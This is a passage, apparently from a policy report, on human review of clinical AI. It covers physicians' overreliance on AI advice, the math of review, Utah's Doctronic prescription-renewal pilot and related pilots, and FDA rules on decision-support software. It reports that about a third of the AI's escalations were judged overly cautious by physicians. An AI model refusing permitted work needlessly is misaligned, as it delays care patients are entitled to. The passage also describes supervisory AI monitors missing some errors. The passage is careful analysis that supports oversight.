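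Wrong advice is more persuasive when it seems well sourced. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature, and could change their answers. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been to harder questions.

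Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, while correct advice fixed a wrong judgment in 29. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the 7 percent doesn't measure how often wrong advice swayed pathologists. Time pressure didn't make wrong advice overturn correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

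The same problem affects *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial where pathologists reviewed samples with and without AI. They adopted a wrong prediction, and became less accurate as a result, in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so the pathologists made this mistake in a tenth of the cases where they could have.

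*Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 percent.

### Counting the errors that remain

The number of errors that reach patients depends heavily on the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose a system produces 10,000 draft orders and 100 of them (1 percent) are wrong. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors, 30 reach patients. If they catch 30 percent, 70 do. Both rates are within the range that the experiments suggest.

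Now suppose the supplier halves the error rate, and the reviewers become less attentive because they find fewer errors. If their catch rate drops from 70 to 30 percent, 35 of the 50 remaining errors reach patients, compared with 30 before the improvement. A much larger improvement would still help. With 10 errors in 10,000 drafts, even the inattentive reviewers would miss seven.

Reviewers might well lose attention when errors are rare. Someone who checks 50 drafts a day encounters an error about every two days if 1 percent of drafts are wrong, but only about once every 20 working days if 0.1 percent are. Between errors, skimming a draft has the same result as reading it carefully.

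The mammogram experiment and the trial by Qazi and colleagues can't measure this effect because the researchers planted so many errors, in 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the first study and in three of six cases in the second. This may have put participants on their guard, in which case reviewers in a real clinic would catch a smaller share of errors. But clinicians who use the same tool for months may learn where it tends to fail, which nobody can do in an experiment with six cases.

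When errors are rare, reviewers also need more time to catch each one. At two minutes per draft, reading 10,000 drafts takes 333 hours. That is about five hours per error caught if reviewers catch 70, but 111 hours if there are only ten errors and they catch three. This may still be worthwhile if the errors could kill someone, but it is harder to justify for a badly worded appointment letter.

### Doctors alone, AI alone and the two together

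A doctor with AI can do worse than the AI alone, though people often assume the pair will do at least as well as either one separately. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour for up to six written cases, with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for the others, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

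AI advice did help doctors in two later trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes. In a second trial by Goh (2025), physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than those without it, though they took longer. In a trial by Everett (2026), diagnosis improved whether AI gave the first or second opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone in either trial.

Physicians in the CORA study got 70.8 percent of decisions right before seeing its answers and 82.6 percent afterward, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the same 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 that it got right. In most of those 67, the physicians had been wrong at first and didn't accept the correction.

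If an AI is right with probability *a*, and the doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *s* of its right answers, their combined accuracy is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*. In the CORA study, physicians corrected 34 percent of CORA's errors and wrongly overrode 10 percent of its right answers. At that rate of correction, they would have had to override fewer than 5 percent of its right answers to be more accurate than CORA alone. If an AI is right 99 percent of the time, even a doctor who corrects 70 percent of its errors must override fewer than 0.7 percent of its right answers to improve on its accuracy.

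The formula gives every error the same weight, although some do more harm than others. If a clinician wrongly rejects a good refill draft, the patient may wait a day, but if she approves a double dose, the patient may faint. Adding a clinician can therefore lower the average score and still prevent harm, especially if the clinician can only approve a draft or send it back for a second look.

Results from written cases may also not carry over to hospital wards, partly because somebody has already selected the relevant facts in a written case. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for a test result. She also gets interrupted and has to live with the consequences of her decision. These differences could make her better or worse at catching errors.

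Some studies have tested clinical AI in more realistic settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI suggestions during live conversations with simulated patients and still found signs of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, but a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had used it from those of doctors who hadn't. This is reassuring, but doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, and the comparison doesn't show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

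### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A reviewer has to be able to judge a case without the AI, and using AI every day might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the colon with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that helps to spot adenomas. The study compared colonoscopies from before and after the AI was introduced, all of them done without it.

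The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The main objection is that the study was observational. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that once the centers had the AI, they chose at random which colonoscopies to do with it. But the important comparison is between two periods, and the centers' patients, staffing or workload could have changed between them. According to Scimex, the researchers acknowledge the limits of this design and call for more research.

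The cause is also uncertain. The study covered only September 2021 to March 2022, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when working without the software, which would be easier to reverse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura, draws a more hopeful conclusion about the same kind of software.

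Spotting growths on a moving image is very different from checking a prescription. Still, a hospital that relies on clinicians' approval could easily test whether they are losing skill by regularly having them work through some cases without AI and comparing the results over time.

### Ways of arranging the review

Live supervision is the most intensive arrangement. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE interviewed 100 patients at a Boston clinic while a physician watched each chat over a video call. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. But live supervision occupies a physician for the whole chat, so it saves no working time unless the later appointment becomes shorter.

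When Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE, the version of AMIE that may not give individual medical advice, physicians reviewed its note and draft message after the interview. The review took about 40 percent less time than a physician needs for a whole text consultation, although the comparison figure comes from an earlier study. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes.

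The reviewing physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 simulated cases and made them worse in 13. Independent physicians judged that the reviewers had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43 percent of cases. But the reviewers consistently corrected invented details and improved the follow-up plans.

These results may underestimate what reviewers can do, because those in this study had no training in the task and couldn't contact the patient to fill a gap. Random changes are also more likely to worsen a first version that is already good, and the researchers mention this kind of statistical effect as a possible explanation.

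There are alternatives to reading every output. The table compares three arrangements using the earlier illustrative numbers (10,000 outputs, 100 errors, two minutes per output and a 70 percent catch rate). The software is assumed to flag a tenth of the outputs, containing 60 of the 100 errors.

| Arrangement | Outputs read | Reviewer time | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 10,000 | 333 hours | 70 | 30 |
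| Flagged outputs only | 1,000 | 33 hours | 42 | 58 |
| Random 5 percent sample | 500 | 17 hours | 3 or 4 | 96 or 97 |

Reviewing only flagged outputs is by far the most efficient arrangement if the flags are good. But a plausible misreading, like the wrong lisinopril dose, raises no flag. Vedadi and colleagues describe existing services that use versions of these arrangements, but don't give detection rates. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a response. At the telehealth company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes.

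Reviewing a random sample of outputs protects few patients directly, but it lets reviewers estimate how often the system fails. In the example, reviewers who read 500 random outputs have a 97 percent chance of catching at least one error, and each error they find may lead them to others with the same cause. Sampling is a good addition to the other two arrangements because it also covers outputs that raised no flag or that a tired reviewer approved.

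Flags can also help someone who reads everything decide where to look closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this by giving 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

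This is one of the more promising results, but other models may detect errors that researchers planted more easily than errors that models naturally share. The four models in the South Korean cancer study seemed to share errors in this way. A green light on a shared error could make the reviewer even more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Explaining the AI's reasoning seems less reliable. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

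### What else the reviewer contributes

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. A patient who has been harmed needs somebody who can explain the decision, correct it and answer for it, which a doctor who has signed the order can do and software can't.

A doctor's signature provides little accountability if the doctor had no realistic chance of noticing the error. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in US malpractice law, in which physicians are responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. They add that standard evaluations don't measure the work of catching a system's errors, so a hospital may not know how much work its reviewers have to do. A hospital could also establish accountability without having someone read every output, by making a named physician responsible for the system's overall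 results and giving her the power to switch it off.

Patients may also trust AI more when they know a doctor is involved. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, patients' attitudes to AI improved after they talked to AMIE. However, a physician spoke to each of them right after the chat, and all of them had an appointment with a doctor within five days. No comparison group used AMIE without these safeguards, so the study can't show how much the doctors contributed to patients' trust.

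The best argument for human review is that a doctor may know things that aren't in the record. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors' and its treatment plans as similarly safe, but they found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was unequal because the doctors had seen the patients and read AMIE's notes beforehand, but that extra information is what a doctor can add. A reviewer who only reads an AI's summary doesn't have it unless she already knows the patient or calls them.

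## What has happened where medical software was allowed to act alone?

Some medical software has acted without a clinician's approval for about ten years, mostly in devices built for one narrow job. Their makers tested them beforehand, and the devices return unclear cases to a person. Utah has gone further with a pilot in which generative AI renews prescriptions. By late October 2026, the state had not announced that the software could skip a physician's prior review, although news reports in January had described the pilot as AI prescribing without doctors.

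### Eye screening, insulin and chest X-rays

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often before the patient notices a change in vision. In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which looks for this damage in photographs that staff take at an ordinary doctor's office. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, and no doctor interprets the photographs first. It is for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with this eye disease. If the photographs are too poor to grade, the software gives no result, and the clinic retakes them or sends the patient to a specialist.

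*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics. The software detected 87.2 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others. About one in eight patients with more than mild disease therefore got a false all-clear. The software could detect the disease at the next yearly screening, but it may miss the same eye again for the same reason.

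Automated insulin delivery acts far more often. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. Patients still have to enter their meals, because injected insulin works too slowly for the software to correct the rise in glucose after they eat. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested one such system on 168 people. The share of time patients spent in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent with automation and stayed at 59 percent in the comparison group. One person using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a fault in the pump's tubing set. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump returns to preset rates and the patient takes over.

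ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European clearance in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It writes a report only when it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal, and a radiologist reads the rest. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested it on existing X-rays of 1,529 Danish patients. The software left 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images for a radiologist, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. But it identified only 120 of the 429 normal images as normal, about 8 percent of all the images. Ten of the 130 images it would have reported alone were abnormal. That share would be smaller among healthier patients, since nearly three quarters of the images in this study were abnormal.

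These devices all work from an image or a measurement, so researchers could count their errors before anyone relied on them. Their designers also decided in advance what should happen when the software can't do the task. ChestLink leaves most normal images to radiologists to avoid missing abnormal ones, and an insulin pump that loses its sensor works as an ordinary pump. A prescription renewal is also a single task, but the information needed to decide it may be in a hospital letter, a blood test or the patient's memory.

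### How the Utah pilot works

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for the prescription pilot. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. It allows Doctronic, a health-technology start-up, to renew existing prescriptions for Utah residents for 12 months. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, says it started in December. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch.

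A patient proves her identity through an outside verification service and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and refers the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

The software then interviews the patient by text. It confirms how and why the patient takes the drug, asks whether the drug is working, and checks for side effects, interactions, allergies, recent illness and overdue blood tests. If it determines that a renewal is appropriate under clinical guidelines, it prepares one for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It must not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. A patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to a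 physician.

People fixed the order of these stages, so the pilot is closer to a workflow than to an open-ended agent. But the AI interviews the patient and then decides whether they should get the drug. In the earlier example of a renewal workflow, written rules and a clinician determine that.

The woman in that example could use Doctronic, because lisinopril is on its drug list. The software asks every patient about new symptoms, so her dizziness would probably come up. Her potassium of 5.9 might not, because Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed and the software would depend on her to know the test result. If a hospital had halved her dose and she had collected new tablets, the newer prescription would send her case to a physician. But the pharmacy record wouldn't show the change if the hospital had told her to cut her old tablets in half.

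### Has the software acted alone?

The signed agreement provides for three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterward. In the third phase, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Other accounts of the review process differ. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, a report on a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, describes autonomous operation after 250 reviewed renewals and omits the second phase's later reviews. Becker's reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10 percent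 of cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the conflicting thresholds to an amendment to the agreement. The state at first let the pilot advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office gives no date for the change.

This rule is much stricter. The original drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular and women's health drugs. If the groups follow these classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups can advance. A frequently requested class could reach the second phase while a rarely requested one is still in the first.

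None of the state's documents shows that any group has advanced. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), written in April, states that the pilot was in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare found it still in that phase after seven months. The late-October version of the office's FAQ states that moving to the second phase requires the office's approval, but it announces no approval. The pilot's 12-month term also ended in October. The FAQ states that the office must decide whether to extend it, but records no decision.

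So far, the Utah pilot provides evidence only about AI supervised by physicians. The plan is for AI to renew prescriptions without physicians in later stages, though some reports mistakenly say it already does.

### The first five months of results

In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time.

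The 97 percent agreement rate is biased upward. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. If two physicians had reviewed every case, the second would probably have objected to some renewals that the first had approved.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would want more information on about 65 of them, and both physicians would object to about 22. In the pilot's second phase, all 720 would go straight to the pharmacy. Physicians would find the doubtful ones later, possibly after patients had started taking the tablets.

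The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28 percent of cases. Physicians agreed with 69 percent of its clinical escalations and called the rest overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save patients some needless delays, but the published agreement rates would no longer apply to the system in use.

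These numbers have a more basic limit, because Doctronic's own physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention that a hospital had halved her dose, the AI and both physicians could agree on the wrong renewal. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, officials told the state's medical board that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. Agreement is a sensible standard for matters of judgment, but it can't reveal a fact that neither the AI nor the clinicians had. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could help if the evaluators also obtain patients' full records.

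After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside security testing found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about convenience, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories. Because a physician approved every renewal, the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence that the AI would be safe acting alone.

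### Doctors' objections and the missing medical record

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals that a physician doesn't review at the time of the request, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse.

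The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the clinical objection only for the first phase. For later phases, the state said the AI must prove safe in each phase before the next can begin. The board had also called the failure to consult it a major concern, and the state promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight.

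The dispute then turned to medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a full health record can contain information missing from a dispensing record, such as recent blood tests, a new kidney diagnosis or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It also concedes that these gaps matter most in the care of chronic illness, which is the purpose of Doctronic's service.

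The office nevertheless advised against requiring access to the full record. It argues that ordinary care often doesn't meet that standard either. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they don't have, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. A strict requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1 percent of Utah adults by one estimate. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline.

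The comparison with ordinary care is partly fair, but a pharmacist's emergency refill covers a gap until the prescriber can be reached, whereas Doctronic's renewals can take the place of contact with the prescriber for longer. The office also argues, less convincingly, that a full record would add only modest safety because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes lisinopril, whose users need regular blood tests. It also includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the memorandum itself notes that a kidney test is relevant to metformin and some blood pressure drugs.

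For some other drugs, the office proposed much tighter rules. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and refer the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90 and need current laboratory values on file. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The state has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

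These changes bring the pilot closer to the fixed renewal workflow, but the office's proposed blood-test rule does not cover lisinopril.

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, found it unclear from the contract how far Doctronic would be accountable if a prescribing error injured a patient. The office later found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and limited most damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot.

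### The critique in the New England Journal of Medicine

Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois, I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School and Ravi Parikh of Emory University have published the most detailed outside criticism. They question autonomous renewals on both medical and legal grounds, according to Technology Networks' summary of their paper.

Their medical objection is that a patient's health can change between renewals, so a clinician should stay involved. They also doubt that automatic renewal addresses most of the reasons people stop taking their drugs, such as cost, side effects or a complicated schedule.

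Doctronic can reply that its software asks about changes in health at every renewal, and that patients can renew only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician. Oskowitz told Politico that the AI performs more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". No evidence supports the last claim. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited its own study, in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study doesn't show how well the AI detects that a long-standing prescription no longer suits a patient.

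The two sides disagree less than they seem to about why patients miss medication. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes only about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including cost, and claims to solve "one pain point". The company and the state cite an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year linked to missed medication, but faster renewals could prevent only some of them, and the pilot has not yet measured whether patients take their drugs more regularly.

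The first legal objection is that the software does not appear to have gone through FDA review before its release. Gerke argues that if the software is an unproven medical device, a state waiver can't make it lawful under federal law. The Utah office replies that its agreements waive only state rules and don't affect the FDA's authority. That is correct, but Doctronic may still have needed the FDA's permission. Early in the pilot, the FDA declined to comment to Politico and described the matter as outside its purview. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said the state was looking after its own authority and the FDA would work out its position.

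The critics also question whether software may legally prescribe. Federal law requires a licensed practitioner to authorize a refill, and Gerke reads this to mean a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe under certain conditions, which suggests that its sponsors think the law needs to change.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that every refill carries a licensed physician's name and that the physician approves it directly or through a protocol set for the AI. This is a good answer while a physician reads each renewal first. In the second phase, however, the physician would have approved the protocol in advance but not that patient's refill. The state's agreement also shields physicians from some professional discipline if their only role is to be the named prescriber, apparently because the state thought they might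 need the protection.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah has approved several more pilots. The first of them, with Legion Health, covers only maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions and excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

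These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement uses the same kind of comparison as a benchmark but sets no required figure. The company's reported rate of agreement, 91 percent, or 97 percent with the second opinion, would fall short of Legion's standard. The drugs and counting methods differ, but the comparison shows how much depends on a number that regulators have to choose. It doesn't address how much a few hundred reviewed cases can prove about rare harm.

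Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three further pilots that the state announced on October 5, 2026.

| Pilot | What the AI does | Review at first | Review later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 common drugs | Before release, for 250 prescriptions per drug group | Every renewal afterward, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Before release, for 250 requests | 1,000 requests afterward, then monthly samples |
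| August AI | Renews long-term drugs for stable adults | Before release | Afterward |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels | Before release, for 100 patients | Weekly for 400 patients, then at least 10% a month |
| Expect Fitness | Plans pelvic floor exercises | Physical therapists review the plans | Lighter review, with regulators' written approval |

Nolla's pilot goes beyond renewals because the AI chooses a patient's first treatment. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software then grades the acne and chooses among eight topical treatments. It may not prescribe pills, and the state's rules exclude patients from automatic prescribing if they are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. Nolla met the medical board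 before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

In some ways, Nolla's pilot is more like the older narrow devices than Doctronic's service is. Its AI treats one condition, works partly from an image and can prescribe only drugs whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But IDx-DR went through a trial with preset targets before clinics could use it, while Nolla's pilot is supposed to produce much of that evidence as it treats patients. This may be acceptable for acne cream, where most mistakes are mild and easy to reverse. John Whyte of the AMA disagrees and doubts that AI practicing alone can meet the standards expected of doctors.

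The state also requires a safeguard for pilots like Nolla's that doesn't depend on a routine review to find the problem. A company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians must then resume reviewing every prescription before its release. This gives an AI that chooses treatments a fallback somewhat like the insulin pump's preset rate, but only if someone recognizes the event and links it to the software.

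### ADVOCATE and autonomous heart care

The US government is funding a more ambitious project, ADVOCATE, through ARPA-H, its agency for high-risk health research. The program aims to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease between appointments, including decisions about medication, and to obtain FDA authorization for them. The plan includes a separate agent to monitor the clinical one for unsafe behavior.

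The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* evidently describes the same program. In mid-2026, the administration planned to offer more than $50 million in research awards for conversational AI that delivers heart care. One imagined use is answering a call from someone with heart attack symptoms. Doctronic, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several universities were among those providing support. No awards had been made yet, so the program had no results from patients.

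Managing heart disease is much harder than reading a retinal photograph, because a change that helps one problem can worsen another, as in the earlier example of heart failure and high potassium. The safe fallback is also less obvious, because leaving the dose unchanged may be dangerous.

The supervisory agent could catch some mistakes, but it needs its own testing. The second model that screened g-AMIE's messages let medical advice through in one in ten consultations, and two models may miss the same mistakes. ADVOCATE's developers will have to measure how many of the clinical agent's dangerous decisions the supervisor catches, and how quickly a human clinician can take over after it catches one.

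## How do regulators treat each degree of autonomy?

US device law gives software makers a strong reason to keep a doctor involved. The FDA usually requires authorization for software that raises urgent alarms or acts alone, but usually not for software that handles paperwork or advises a doctor who can check the advice. European law depends more on how serious the decision is, and it covers most software that advises on diagnosis or treatment, even when a doctor has the final say. Lawmakers in both places wrote the rules with products in mind that do tasks the maker fixes in advance, so the rules fit open-ended agents badly.

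### Four versions of one product

The FDA regulates AI as a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. As the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, explains, the agency typically leaves scheduling and billing tools alone. Congress confirmed this in 2016, when it excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers administrative support, such as billing, claims and appointments. Another covers clinical decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

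1. The software doesn't process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or a monitor.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives her recommendations. Advice to patients doesn't qualify.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

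Suppose a supplier offers the clinic four versions of its lisinopril software.

| Version | What it does | Exclusions | Likely US status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and billing | Books the blood test and prepares the bill | Falls under the administrative exclusion | Not a device |
| Checkable recommendation | Advises the doctor to renew and shows the test results and guideline | Can meet all four decision-support criteria | Outside FDA review |
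| Urgent alert | Warns of a dangerous potassium level that needs treatment within minutes | Fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor has no time to review the basis | Device |
| Acting alone | Renews the prescription or changes the dose itself | Fails the third and fourth, because no professional receives a recommendation | Device |

The alert would also fail the first criterion if it analyzed the tracing from a heart monitor instead of a potassium value in the record. The law applies to each function separately, so if a product books blood tests and raises alarms, only the alarm function is a device.

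The supplier can sell the second version without sending the FDA any evidence that its advice is right, but it would probably have to show the FDA that the fourth version is safe and effective. Adding a doctor's signature can therefore save the supplier a lot of work. The exclusion relies on the doctor to catch mistakes, but in the CORA study described earlier, physicians corrected only about a third of the system's errors. The four criteria don't require a supplier to measure how often doctors correct its software's errors.

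None of the criteria concerns who chooses the steps. An agent that decides for itself how to search a chart could qualify for the exclusion as long as the doctor it advises can review the basis for its advice. Fixed steps still help the maker indirectly, because a workflow can show the doctor the exact rule and potassium value it used. An LLM's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so it is debatable whether a doctor who reads one has reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

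### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The statute is short, so makers depend on the FDA's guidance to know what it covers. In 2022, the agency interpreted the third criterion strictly and treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. Makers who wanted the exclusion had to offer the doctor a list of options. The refill software might have had to show "renew, lower the dose or see the patient" even when only renewal made sense.

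In its revised guidance of January 6, 2026, the FDA said it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy, called enforcement discretion, gives makers less legal protection than a statutory exclusion, because the software may still legally be a device and the FDA can change its policy without Congress.

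The maker also has to judge when only one option is appropriate. Renewal may be the only appropriate option for a patient with normal tests and no symptoms, but for the patient who gets dizzy when she stands up, a doctor might reasonably renew the drug, lower the dose or ask for a home blood pressure reading first.

The FDA kept most of its other limits. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency still considers whether software supports or replaces a professional's judgment, and whether the professional can review the basis for its advice. Software that issues urgent alerts, analyzes images or advises patients directly still counts as a medical device. The revision therefore lets unregulated software go further toward a conclusion, but that conclusion must still go to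 a doctor. A doctor can read one recommendation faster than three, but may also be more likely to accept it without thinking.

### Why approval methods fit variable output poorly

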